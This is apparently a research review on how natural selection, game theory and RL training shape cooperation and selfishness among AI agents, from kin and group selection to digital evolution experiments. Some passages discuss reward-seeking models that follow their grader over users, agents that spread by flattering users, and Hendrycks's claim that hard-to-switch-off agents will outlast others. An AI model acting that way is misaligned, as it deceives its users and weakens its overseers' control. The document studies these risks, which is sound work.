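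With a benefit of 3, even three neighbours are too many, so this mechanism does little for agents that deal with hundreds of others equally. Counting contacts may overstate the problem if an agent deals mostly with a few of them. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* (Allen, Lippner and Nowak, 2019) replaces the number of neighbours, *k*, with an "effective degree" that accounts for differences in the strength of ties.

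### Competition between groups

Nowak's model of group selection divides a population into *m* groups of at most *n* members. Individuals help only members of their own group, and their copies join that group. A group that reaches full size occasionally splits in two, and a randomly chosen group then dies. Defectors multiply faster than cooperators in any mixed group, but groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often than groups of defectors.

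The condition in the table assumes many groups. With *b* = 3, *c* = 1 and up to ten members per group, it requires more than five groups. Nowak's more exact version, which replaces *m* with *m* − 2, requires more than seven. Migration makes cooperation harder to sustain because defectors can move into successful groups. If each group receives an average of μ migrants over its lifetime, the condition becomes *b*/*c* > 1 + μ + *n*/*m*. With twenty groups of up to ten members and the same *b* and *c*, that average must be below 1.5.

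Cooperation can grow overall even when selfish agents reproduce more than cooperators inside every group. Suppose there are two groups of ten agents, one with nine cooperators and one with a single cooperator. Each cooperator loses 1 and produces a benefit of 3, which the other nine members share equally. The number of copies each agent leaves is two plus its payoff, and the agent then disappears. In the cooperative group, a cooperator leaves 3.67 copies on average and the defector leaves 5.

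| | Cooperators | Defectors | Share of cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, before | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Group A, after | 33 | 5 | 87% |
| Group B, before | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| Group B, after | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| Both groups, before | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Both groups, after | 34 | 26 | 57% |

The share of cooperators falls within both groups but rises overall, because the group with more cooperators grows much faster. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

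The Price equation, which George Price derived in 1970, separates the two effects. In the form that Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives, it reads

Δ*E*(*z*) = Cov(*w*, *z*) + *E*(*w*Δ*z*)

Here *z* is a trait, and *w* is fitness relative to the average, not the chance of another round. *E* is an average over the population, and Δ is the change from parents to offspring. *Cov* is the covariance, which is positive if units with more of the trait tend to have higher fitness. If the units are groups and *z* is a group's share of cooperators, the covariance measures the advantage of cooperative groups, and the last term measures the losses inside groups. In the example, the covariance adds 10.7 percentage points and the losses subtract 4.0, so cooperation rises by 6.7 points.

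This gain does not last if the same two groups keep growing. The overall share of cooperators peaks at 68% after four rounds, falls below half by the eighth and then heads towards zero. By that time nearly everyone belongs to group A, where defectors are taking over, and group B has almost no cooperators. For cooperation to last, new groups must keep forming, and some of them must have many more cooperators than others.

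Reshuffling all the agents at random would not be enough, because cooperators and defectors would then have equally helpful partners on average, and defectors would again be ahead by 1. *Coexistence and cooperation in structured habitats* describes a cycle that can work, in which small populations start with different proportions of two strains, grow separately and then mix before the next cycle. If each group starts from only a few founders, chance alone creates large differences between groups. A developer would preserve such differences by copying a whole successful team to start new ones, but would erase them by drawing each team's members from a common pool.

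### Are kin selection and group selection the same theory?

Biologists have disagreed about group selection for decades. Martins and Nomura (2026) recount in *Beyond formal equivalence* that early supporters often explained behaviour by its benefit to the group or species. In the 1960s, George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued that selection within groups would usually be stronger than selection between them, and kin selection became one of the preferred explanations. Theorists later revived group selection in models that include selection at both levels, which raised the question of whether it differs from kin selection.

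The two-group example shows why many think it doesn't. A cooperator's partners cooperate 80% of the time on average, and a defector's partners 20%, so relatedness is the difference, 0.6. Hamilton's rule correctly predicts that cooperation will spread, since 0.6 × 3 is greater than 1. The extra help that cooperators receive adds 15.0 percentage points and the cost of helping subtracts 8.3, which gives the same total rise of 6.7. Gardner concludes that the two theories describe the same process and differ only in how they divide it into parts.

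Taylor and Nowak object that a shared method of calculation does not make kin selection and group selection the same process. Animals that recognise their relatives can favour them in a well-mixed population with no groups. Groups can also compete in cultural evolution even if their members are not genetic relatives, and Taylor and Nowak think it would be strange to call that kin selection. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* partly agrees, treating the two methods as equivalent but denying that kin selection is a special kind of group selection.

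Van Veelen (2020) raises a more mathematical objection in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim*. Hamilton's rule works for groups if one more cooperator always makes the same difference. It can fail if, for example, cooperating is useful only when enough other members do it too. Researchers can still calculate values of *b* and *c* that make the rule fit any particular generation, but van Veelen shows that those values then change with the make-up of the population. Gardner replies that the standard calculation gives the correct effect of selection however complicated the interactions are, and that the Price equation is meant to define selection rather than predict its course.

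Both claims are correct, and they concern different tasks. Describing how selection changed one generation is not enough to predict where the population will settle, so van Veelen's objection matters more for that purpose. Few researchers now take an extreme position. Martins and Nomura found 68 studies that discussed equivalence substantively. Of these, 12 affirmed it without qualification, 3 rejected it, 39 said it depends on the case, and 14 accepted the mathematical equivalence but held that the theories explain different things.

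### Mixtures and near-full cooperation

Nowak's payoffs make lasting mixtures of cooperators and defectors look rarer than they are. In his game, defecting gains the same amount, *c*, against a cooperator as against a defector, so under kin, network or group selection one type always takes over. Taylor and Nowak studied prisoner's dilemmas in which the two gains differ. They found that these three mechanisms can produce a stable mixture if defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. If it gains more against a defector, the mechanisms can make the population bistable, meaning that whichever type starts out common enough takes over.

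The usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1 satisfy the condition for a mixture, since 3 + 1 is less than 5 + 0. With groups of up to 100 members, defectors take over if there are fewer than 50 groups, cooperators take over if there are more than 100, and the two coexist in between. With 70 groups, the balance is 40% cooperators under Taylor and Nowak's equations.

Van Veelen's version of Hamilton's rule gives similar results when the value of help depends on whether both agents help. Suppose *b* is 3 and *c* is 1, but two agents that help each other duplicate some work, so each receives 1 less. If relatedness is 0.6, cooperators spread when they make up less than half the population and decline when they make up more, so the population settles at half cooperators. If mutual help is instead worth an extra 0.5 to each agent and relatedness is 0.25, cooperators spread only once they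 exceed a third of the population. AI agents that duplicate each other's work may therefore be more likely to settle at a mixture of cooperators and non-cooperators than agents with complementary skills.

With reciprocity, tit-for-tat and constant defection cannot form a stable mixture in these models, because a population of defectors always resists invasion. The population is likely to end up almost entirely cooperating or almost entirely defecting or, once unconditional cooperators enter, to cycle between the two, as Imhof and colleagues described.

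Continuous competition between groups can also hold a population at intermediate levels of cooperation. Nowak assumed that groups split so rarely that each one comes to contain a single type before it splits. *The Replicator Dynamics for Multilevel Selection in Evolutionary Games* (Cooney, 2018) models selection acting at the same time within and between infinitely many large groups. If all-cooperator groups are the fittest, stronger competition between groups shifts the steady state from all-defector groups towards all-cooperator groups.

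Some groups do best with a mix of cooperators and defectors. Cooney found that in these cases the population always ends up with fewer cooperators than the best mix requires, even if selection between groups is infinitely stronger than selection within them. If the best groups are half cooperators and half defectors, cooperation cannot survive at all. In *Steady-State and Dynamical Behavior of a PDE Model of Multilevel Selection*, Alexiou and Cooney (2024) modelled direct contests between pairs of groups and again found that the average payoff seems unable to exceed that of an all-cooperator group. A collective held together by competition with rivals could therefore be stable and still perform worse than it would with a different mix of cooperators and defectors.

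*Beneficial laggards* finds that cooperators and free riders can coexist stably under different assumptions. In its model, a group needs a certain number of contributors to succeed, and further contributions are largely wasted. Free riders benefit the group to the extent that they keep it from investing too much.

### Choosing partners and leaving

Agents that can choose their partners may not need to retaliate, because they can avoid defectors. The simulations in *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* combined choice with reputation and produced about 96% cooperation in groups of 100. Cooperation was 95% in groups of ten but fell to 71% in groups of four, where members had few alternative partners and defectors invaded in cycles. Adding individuals that never cooperate to the larger groups reduced cooperation to 81%.

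Without reputation, the threat of leaving deters defection only if defectors have trouble finding new partners. Suppose cooperators stay with each other and earn 2 per round, while a defector takes 3 from a cooperator, who then leaves. If the defector finds another cooperator immediately, it earns 3 every round, more than the cooperators do. If it spends an average of *s* rounds searching, it earns 3/(1 + *s*) per round, which is less than 2 when *s* is more than half a round. Lasting partnerships help lengthen the search by taking cooperators out of the pool of available partners. Taylor and Nowak regard this process as a special form of direct reciprocity, since cooperators end up with longer relationships than defectors.

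When agents can leave the game, like the loners described earlier, cooperation usually rises and falls in cycles rather than holding steady. Leaving also does not direct help towards cooperators.

### Punishment and the second-order free-rider problem

Cooperators could also punish defectors. Suppose a punisher cooperates and then, if its partner has defected, gives up 0.5 to take 2 from it. A defector who meets a punisher keeps only 1 of its 3, which is less than the 2 that punishers earn from each other, so defectors cannot invade a population of punishers. But punishers have trouble invading a population of defectors, because when they are rare they give up 0.5 at nearly every meeting. They do better than defectors only when they make up more than 60% of the population.

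Agents that cooperate but never punish can undermine even an established population of punishers. They benefit from orderly behaviour without giving up anything to enforce it, which economists and biologists call second-order free-riding. When there are no defectors, these agents earn exactly as much as punishers, so they can become common by chance. Whenever a defector appears, they earn more than punishers. Once fewer than half the agents punish, a defector's average payoff exceeds the cooperators' 2, and defection spreads again. Fining agents that fail to punish creates the same problem again, because imposing those fines also lowers an agent's payoff.

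For this reason, Nowak does not count punishment as a sixth mechanism. Punishment can raise the level of cooperation, but the evolutionary models that include it also rely on reputation, networks or competition between groups. The effect of these may not need to be strong. If one partner in a hundred defects, punishers get only 0.005 less per meeting than other cooperators, and a slightly better reputation could make up for that.

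Refusing to help avoids much of the problem, because an agent that refuses keeps the resources it would have used to help. Under stern-judging, helping a bad agent also damages the helper's reputation, so agents have a reason not to be lenient. Alternatively, the shared service could impose the penalty, as the ticket site would by blocking assistants that send duplicates. No assistant would then have to use its own resources to punish another, but whoever runs the site would have to detect the duplicates and would become a partial central controller.

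### Ostrom's rules for shared resources

Human communities have dealt with similar problems in practice. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom compared fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that their users managed themselves, some of them for centuries. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom identified eight features that the long-lasting arrangements tended to share:

1. Clear boundaries determine who may use the resource and what it includes.
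2. Rules on use and contributions suit local conditions.
3. Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
4. Monitors watch the resource and its users, and are users themselves or answer to them.
5. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness and number of violations.
6. Users have quick and cheap ways to settle disputes.
7. Governments respect the users' right to organise.
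8. Larger systems consist of several layers of smaller organisations.

Several of these features strengthen the mechanisms above. Boundaries keep the benefits of restraint among those who practise it, and monitoring makes reputations better known. Small initial penalties limit the damage from honest mistakes. In some irrigation systems, monitoring takes almost no extra effort. When farmers take turns, the next farmer is already waiting at the canal and will notice if the current one takes water for too long. The waiting farmer gains directly from enforcing the rule and so has little temptation to leave the job to others.

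The ticket site could copy some of Ostrom's rules by admitting only registered assistants, publishing how many requests each one sends, and slowing down repeat offenders before banning them. It would be harder to reproduce the circumstances in which those rules worked. The farmers and fishers depended on one resource for their living and expected to have the same neighbours for years, so exclusion was a serious threat. It is a much weaker threat to an assistant whose owner can replace it overnight.

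## How selection reaches AI agents, and whether it favours selfishness

Owners select among AI agents when they replace one assistant with another, developers when they choose which model to build on, and training programs when they strengthen some of a model's habits. Each process copies something different for a different reason, so selection can favour restraint at one level and selfishness at another.

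### Who selects, and what they copy

An agent has several parts that people can copy separately. Gorbachev (2026), in *Compound Agents Agenda*, lists among them the model, a router that decides which model handles the next step, a harness (the software around the model) and the history of past interactions.

| Level | Who selects | What they copy | What they look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | A grader, human or automatic | Habits of one model | High scores |
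| Development | Developers | Model weights, data and designs | Test results, sales, low costs |
| Use | Owners | Prompts, tools and settings | Good results for themselves |
| Among agents | The agents | Prompts, code, one another's behaviour | Any success they can observe |

The agents a developer rewards may not be the ones that spread. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) distinguishes the score a developer assigns to a line of agents from the line's actual contribution to later generations. For example, if a developer ranks assistants by a safety test but owners keep copying whichever one gets tickets fastest, the owners' choices determine fitness.

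Developers have more reason than owners to stop grabbing, because they serve many customers at once, but restraint can lose them customers. Suppose an owner gains 1 by grabbing, and the site's users lose 3 in total, spread evenly among them. If a developer supplies half the assistants, its customers together lose 1.5 for every 1 that one of them gains, so they would be better off as a group if all its assistants held back. But rival developers' customers would benefit just as much from this restraint and would still gain the extra 1 from grabbing. Customers who compare results will switch to the rivals, unless switching is hard or the site makes grabbing unprofitable.

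### Selection inside training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Habits that lead to high scores tend to displace others, much as successful types do in a population. In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, study why some traits become more common during this process. Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures behind these changes as measurable quantities. They tested it on several models and training set-ups.

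The simplest such pressure is a difference in scores. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to buy a ticket. It grabs in 20 of them, scoring 0.9 on average, and holds back in the other 80, scoring 0.6 on average. Grabbing makes up 20% of the attempts but earns 27% of the points (18 of 66). If training weights each attempt by its score, the share of grabbing rises by 7 percentage points, which is the covariance in the Price equation. A habit can also spread without raising the score if it tends to occur with another habit that does. Inaccuracy spread this way alongside short answers in the market of Pilgrim and colleagues.

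Rare habits are at a disadvantage in training. In a basic form of reinforcement learning, where a single adjustable number controls how often the model grabs, the share of grabbing *y* changes in proportion to *y*²(1 − *y*)² times the difference in average score, whereas the replicator equation uses *y*(1 − *y*). With the same difference in scores, a habit at 1% therefore grows about 640 times more slowly than one at 50%, compared with 25 times under the replicator equation. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* illustrates "rich-get-richer" dynamics, in which a model's starting traits shape what training reinforces. A habit the model never tries gets no score, so developers can influence the result by changing what the model explores, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* recommends.

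Van der Weij and colleagues predict that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work in many settings. If a developer spreads 10,000 training steps over 100 kinds of task, a trick that works in only one kind can be reinforced in about 100 steps, while a general strategy can be reinforced in all 10,000. One general strategy is reward-seeking, in which the model works out what its grader will reward and does that. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can become dominant from a very small starting share if training is varied enough.

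The evidence from real models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that versions of OpenAI's o3 model from later in training more often followed their grader's preferences when these conflicted with what users or developers wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, the blogger vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model, and did not find the effect.

A reward-seeking agent also isn't necessarily selfish towards other agents. A reward-seeking assistant will grab tickets if the grader counts only the ones it gets itself, but will hold back if the grader counts the tickets that all assistants get.

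Trainers can reward good conduct directly. OpenAI reported that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved a model's behaviour on many other tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data was not good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Even where such training works, an assistant that is truthful to its owner may crowd out other people's assistants.

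### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known case for expecting selfish AI is *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), in which Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety uses two premises to argue that the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

One premise is that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development. AI agents can meet Lewontin's three conditions for it. They will differ because armies, companies and private users want different things from them. Later agents will resemble earlier ones because developers reuse code, data and designs. Some kinds will spread faster than others.

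This makes selection possible, and Hendrycks expects competition to make it powerful. Companies that insist on checking every decision will lose to companies that let cheaper and faster AI decide, so people will have less and less say in what the next agents are like. He already sees this trend in the move from the chess computer Deep Blue, whose rules people could inspect, to systems that learn for themselves in ways their makers don't fully understand. AI generations could also be very short, perhaps minutes, so large changes might come quickly.

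The other premise is that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, and a gene for kindness to all cubs would soon disappear because its carriers would have fewer cubs. Hendrycks compares this with two companies, one whose agent is told never to break the law and one whose agent is told only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will copy it. Similarly, an agent that is hard to switch off will outlast one that is easy to switch off.

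Hendrycks calls an agent selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, who in his argument are mostly people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, applies the word even to an AI that helps people develop more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for people to interpret. An agent could be selfish in this sense and still cooperate fully with other agents.

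Hendrycks then considers why the mechanisms behind human cooperation may not protect people:

- **Reciprocity** lasts only while people have something to offer. People rarely cooperate with ravens, and far more capable AIs might have as little reason to cooperate with people.
- **Kin selection** would make AIs favour one another, since people are more closely related to cows than to AIs.
- **Group selection** favours groups that gain from all their members. If people add nothing, groups made up only of AIs will do better than mixed ones. Competition between groups can also make their members hostile to outsiders, as it does among chimpanzees.
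- **Moral reasoning** would help only if AIs can discover moral truths, if those truths are good for people, and if AIs act on them.

Hendrycks gets Hamilton's rule backwards in the passage on kin, writing that the cost-benefit ratio must be greater than relatedness, when it must be less. The conclusion still holds, because relatedness between people and AIs would be too low to meet the correct condition.

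This part of the argument is about how agents would treat people. Hendrycks expects AIs to reciprocate with one another and to favour their own kind, so a population of agents could settle at a high level of cooperation and still be dangerous to everyone else.

The general claim that selection favours selfishness is weaker when applied to how agents treat one another. Selection can preserve cooperation, as in the snowdrift game or among tit-for-tat players, even though Hendrycks is right that a population of complete altruists is unstable because selfish individuals can exploit it. The comparison between the two companies also leaves out any reaction to the less scrupulous agent. Other agents that know its reputation may refuse to deal with it, and it could then lose more than it gains from its extra options.

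Hendrycks's proposed defence depends on cooperation among agents. In an "AI Leviathan", many AIs would band together against any that tried to seize power. Hendrycks warns that this works only if no single agent is stronger than all the others combined. It is also vulnerable to second-order free-riding, because each member would do better by leaving the fight to the rest.

### Selection by people

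The philosophers Boudry and Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that Hendrycks's argument is not compelling as it stands, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. In his talk *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, Boudry says the domestication of animals is a closer comparison. People bred dogs to be friendly and obedient, and they could select AIs for helpfulness and non-aggression even in a highly competitive market. Boudry does not deny that selection can produce selfish software, and he says in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that selection works in computers as well as in living things. The dispute is over whether people will keep control of that selection.

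People can select only for what they notice. Hendrycks points out that an agent may spread by merely appearing useful, for instance by telling users what they want to hear. A dog breeder can usually see whether a dog bites, but a user may never learn how an AI assistant got them a ticket.

A more basic difficulty with the comparison to domestication is that an agent can be helpful to its owner without being helpful to other agents. A guard dog is domesticated, and its owner values it partly because it is hostile to strangers. An assistant that grabs tickets is likewise obedient and useful to its owner. The comparison gives some reason to doubt that AIs will turn against the people who select them, but if those people compete with one another, their choices could make agents more selfish towards each other.

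People can also change copies, not just choose among them. The Price equation has a separate term for changes between parent and offspring, and *Evolutionary AI Control* uses the same division for AI systems. Suppose that in every round grabbers leave 10% more copies than restrained assistants, and the company hosting the assistants then resets 5% of the grabbers to hold back. The population settles at 45% grabbers. If the company resets more than about 9% per round, grabbing dies out. Regular correction can therefore maintain a stable mixture even when restraint would otherwise disappear, but only while the correction continues.

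### Agents whose behaviour stays fixed

Designers can also keep some agents out of the competition by fixing their behaviour and running them no matter how little they earn. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (Song, Cimpeanu and colleagues, 2026) models this with the ultimatum game. A proposer offers a receiver either half or a tenth of a sum of money, and if the receiver rejects the offer, both get nothing. The model has 100 human proposers and 100 human receivers, who tend to copy whoever earns more in their own role. The AI agents never change their behaviour, but people can copy them.

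Song and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed agent:

- Strict receivers reject any offer below half. When selection was weak, a single one was enough to make both human groups fair. When selection was very strong, it took about 58.
- Generous proposers offer half to everyone. They failed completely under very strong selection.
- Discriminating proposers offer half only to receivers who would reject less. About eight of them were enough under very strong selection.

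Generous proposers fail because they give receivers no reason to be strict. They offer half to strict and lenient receivers alike, and lenient receivers also collect the low offers from other proposers that strict receivers reject. Discriminating proposers offer more to strict receivers than to lenient ones, so strictness spreads, and human proposers then have to make fair offers. The model assumes that discriminating proposers always know in advance what each receiver will accept, which they need to know for this to work.

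The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. Under the model's payoffs, when all the people are still unfair, fair offers become more profitable only with more than 80 strict AI receivers, and strictness only with more than 25 discriminating proposers. Below those levels, selection works against the change to fairness, so it has to begin with a run of luck.

The people in this model could equally be AI agents that copy one another, and the same logic applies to the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and an average of ten rounds, tit-for-tat spreads once more than 1/18 of the population uses it. Six fixed tit-for-tat agents among 100 defectors are just enough to pass that threshold. If the six cooperated unconditionally instead, the defectors would just exploit them.

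Fixed agents also avoid second-order free-riding, since selection cannot replace an enforcer that its operator keeps running. But somebody has to pay for them, and Song and colleagues note that such costs could lower overall welfare even while fairness improves. An ordinary owner would have little reason to keep an assistant that gets fewer tickets, but the ticket site might gain enough from orderly queues to run some restrained assistants itself.

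### Whether agents vary enough

Another possible reply to Hendrycks is that AI agents may be too similar for selection to do much, since many run on the same few models. For the same difference in payoff, selection changes the share of grabbers about 25 times more slowly when 99% of assistants hold back than when half do.

Small changes to a model can produce large differences. *Neural Thickets* (2026) reports that many small changes to a trained model's weights produce specialists in different tasks. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained a small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, letting it score its own answers. All 60 versions ended up somewhat different. Some claimed human-like feelings, one became a party loyalist and another produced hyphenated nonsense. Zhong describes this as mostly a toy project, and it did not test cooperation.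 Agents can also differ without any change to the model, as they did in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, where selection acted only on prompts.

Selection can act on a difference only if copies inherit it. In one of Ezaki and colleagues' tests, agents with the same model, instructions and history made different choices, so copying only the successful ones would have produced the same mix of choices. Researchers who find varied behaviour therefore also have to show that copies of the more cooperative agents are more cooperative than copies of the others.

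So the similarity of current agents is a reason to expect slower change rather than none. It also makes sudden change possible, because a developer can alter most of the population overnight by updating a widely used model.

### Why copies do not automatically cooperate

Kin selection cannot favour cooperation in a population of identical agents, even though exact copies look like perfect relatives. Relatedness in Hamilton's rule measures whether cooperators meet cooperators more often than defectors do, and a population of identical agents cannot contain both types. The selection term of the Price equation, which *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) splits into selection between groups and between individuals, is then zero at both levels.

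Suppose 100 copies of one agent meet in random pairs and help each other, and each act of help gives the partner 3 points and takes 1 from the helper. Someone then edits one copy's prompt so that it stops helping. The edited copy now scores 3 per meeting, while the others average about 1.97. All the copies still have the same weights, but their relatedness is about −0.01, because a helpful agent's partner is helpful 98 times out of 99 and the edited agent's partner always is. If owners copy the highest scorer, helping will disappear.

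Copies behave like kin only if they interact mostly with copies of the same agent. If every team consists of copies of a single agent, and the teams differ, relatedness is 1 and helping spreads whenever the recipient gains more than the helper loses. Copies may also sacrifice themselves for a team because they share its reward, which doesn't require kinship.

Copies also tend to decide alike, another advantage that animals mostly lack. If two agents with the same model and information are certain to make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma, they get either 3 each or 1 each, and neither can exploit the other. This certainty disappears if their instructions differ or they choose partly at random. Deciding alike can also be harmful, as when all nine of Ezaki and colleagues' agents crowded onto one server.

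An agent that could recognise its copies might cooperate with them and defect against everyone else. In a population of defectors, it would earn 1 against a defector, as they do against each other, but 3 against a copy, so it could spread from a tiny share even without repeated meetings. A mutant that passes as a copy and then defects would earn 5 against an agent it fools. To prevent this, an agent has to verify what its partner will do, perhaps by reading its code, which researchers have begun to test with language models.

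Mutations in AI agents can also be deliberate. When pairs play two rounds on average, with the same payoffs per round, tit-for-tat can spread only once more than half the population uses it, so a lone mutant would almost certainly fail. A developer that supplies 60% of the agents could pass that threshold with one update. Someone could also design a defector to exploit a particular weakness in the established agents.

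### What argument can settle

Argument alone can rule out some sweeping claims, such as that selection always favours selfishness or that identical agents are safe from defectors.

We can't tell by argument which way selection is pushing in a particular market. Lions and dogs both evolved by selection, so comparing AI agents to them doesn't show whether owners more often copy assistants that grab or assistants that hold back. To find out, researchers would have to record how each assistant treats the others, how many owners copy it, whether the copies behave the same way, and how often agents of the same type meet. A few percentage points in the reset rate can matter. In the example above, grabbers settle at 45% if the company resets 5% of them per round, but die out if it resets 10%.

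## Evolving programs and robots

Researchers can record behaviour and copying directly in a computer experiment, which is hard in a real market. The agents in these experiments have mostly been short programs and simulated robots rather than language models.

### Parasites and cheaters in Tierra

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a virtual computer in which programs compete for memory and processing time. Ray, a biologist, started each run with a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Random errors changed some of the copies. Once the memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, starting with the oldest and those that had made the most errors.

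Parasites typically appeared within the first few million instructions. A single mutation could make a program miscalculate its own length and produce offspring of only 45 instructions, without the code for copying. These offspring could still multiply by running the copying code of a neighbouring program, their host. When parasites became common, few could find a host, so their numbers fell and the hosts recovered. The numbers of both types kept rising and falling, and neither died out.

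Other programs then evolved that took control of any parasite that ran their code and made it copy them instead. They drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. Some of these relatives evolved to copy themselves only in groups, with neighbours passing control to one another. Cheaters then invaded by placing themselves between the neighbours and intercepting control. So cooperation evolved in Tierra without anyone designing it, but like the mixture of Hawks and Mice, it could be invaded by a new type.

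### Robots that could share food

Ray could not set the costs and benefits of helping in Tierra, but Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011) controlled both in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*. They simulated arenas where eight small wheeled robots could push eight food items to a white wall. A robot that delivered an item could keep it for a reward of *c* or share it, which split a reward of *b* equally among the other seven. A small neural network steered each robot and determined whether it shared. Each robot's 33 genes, which started at random values, set the strengths of the network's 33 connections.

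Each population had 200 groups and evolved for 500 generations. Software chose robots with a probability proportional to their rewards, copied their genes with occasional mutations, and formed new groups. To control relatedness, Waibel and colleagues filled the groups with clones. A group of eight identical robots has a relatedness of 1. With seven clones and one different robot, relatedness is about 0.75, because two robots picked at random from the group are identical three times out of four. The researchers combined five levels of relatedness with five cost-benefit ratios and ran 20 separate populations for each combination.

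Hamilton's rule predicted the result every time. Sharing became very common whenever relatedness was greater than *c*/*b* and almost disappeared whenever it was smaller. Many theorists derive the rule for mutations with small effects, but it held here even though about 40% of the mutations Waibel and colleagues tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. However, a shared item was always worth the same no matter how many other robots shared, so the experiment did not test the cases that concern van Veelen, in which the value of helping depends on how many others help.

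Relatedness also favored cooperation in other robot simulations. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots without memory worked in pairs. In all ten runs with random partners, they helped each other less than they would have by accident. Helping became common when each robot's partner was its own clone. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes experiments in which some items were too heavy for one robot to push. When every item was heavy, the robots evolved to push together. When there were light items too, unrelated robots pushed those, while related robots still pushed the heavy ones together.

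In some of the robot populations that Waibel and colleagues bred, mutation or random drift produced a mixture of sharing and not sharing, rather than selection holding the two in a stable balance. Where selection opposed sharing, a little always remained because mutation kept reintroducing it. The stronger the selection against sharing, the less remained. Where relatedness exactly equalled *c*/*b*, selection favoured neither behaviour, so each population drifted to its own level of sharing. Robots in these populations shared about half their items on average.

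To measure how far apart the populations ended, the researchers divided the variance between them by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average level of sharing. The result is 0 if all populations end at the same level and 1 if each ends with all sharing or none. It was 0.204 when relatedness equalled *c*/*b* and less than 0.02 when selection favoured one side. With an average of 50%, 0.204 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points, so the average was a poor guide to any single population.

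### Copying that nobody programmed

Ray wrote Tierra's first self-copying program by hand, and the robots depended on software to breed them. *Computational Life* (2024) reports that self-copying programs tend to arise even from random code, without any explicit goal, when programs interact at random and can modify themselves and one another. They appeared both with and without random mutation.

In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) distinguish the first appearance of a self-copying program from its spread. With 64-byte programs in a very simple language, interaction between programs produced the first self-copying program after about 5 million tests on average. Generating programs at random took 29 million tests, but only 450,000 if about half the bytes were valid instructions. Interaction was therefore not an especially good way to find self-copying programs, but it was necessary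 for their spread, because a program has to write over others to take over the population.

Selection for copying can also temporarily eliminate a useful skill. In *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026) gave mathematical tasks to more than 500,000 random programs. A program that solved its task was more likely to get a chance to interact, but it still had to copy itself. The first successful copiers used all 32 of their bytes for copying, so the population could solve fewer tasks as they spread. Copiers that needed fewer bytes later displaced them, and code for solving tasks filled the freed space.

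### Programs that can steal energy

Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026), in *Tapes Together Strong*, added a conflict between private and common interest to this kind of system. They started with 16,384 programs of 32 random bytes each, in the machine code of the Z80, a simple processor. Time passes in rounds called epochs, and each epoch has four steps:

1. Every program receives 24 units of energy on top of what it has saved, up to a maximum of 255.
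2. The system pairs the programs and joins each pair into a loop of 64 bytes, which both partners can read and change.
3. The partners run their code at the same time, and each instruction costs the program that runs it 1 unit. A program's chance of running the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy, so a program with three quarters of the energy runs about three quarters of the instructions.
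4. The system cuts the loop in half and returns both programs to the population.

Programs have no built-in command for reproduction, so a program multiplies only if its code writes a copy of itself over its partner. Jha and colleagues could write such a program by hand in 11 bytes, so 24 units of energy per epoch were enough for it to copy itself and still save some.

They also added an instruction called STEAL, which takes a fixed amount of energy from the partner but passes on only 80% of it. A theft of 16 units therefore gives the stealing program 12.8 and destroys 3.2. Jha and colleagues call a program a defector if it steals while copying itself and a cooperator if it does not. With one theft of 16 per meeting and 11 units spent on copying, their formulas give these changes in a program's energy:

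| | The partner does not steal | The partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Do not steal | 13 | −3 |
| Steal | 25.8 | 9.8 |

Stealing earns 12.8 more whatever the partner does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If these payoffs alone determined how many copies a program leaves, programs that steal would take over a well-mixed population. But in runs of six million epochs with random pairing and ongoing mutation, stealing stayed low, even when programs could adjust how much they stole.

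One published trace shows how a cooperator can win. The defector begins with 157 units of energy and its partner with 200. After the first theft, the defector has 168 and the partner 184. The partner then overwrites the first two bytes of the defector's code. A second theft gives the defector the larger share of the energy, but when its code loops back to the start, the altered bytes send it to an instruction to stop. The partner then copies itself over the defector, and the new copy gets the 177 units the defector had left.

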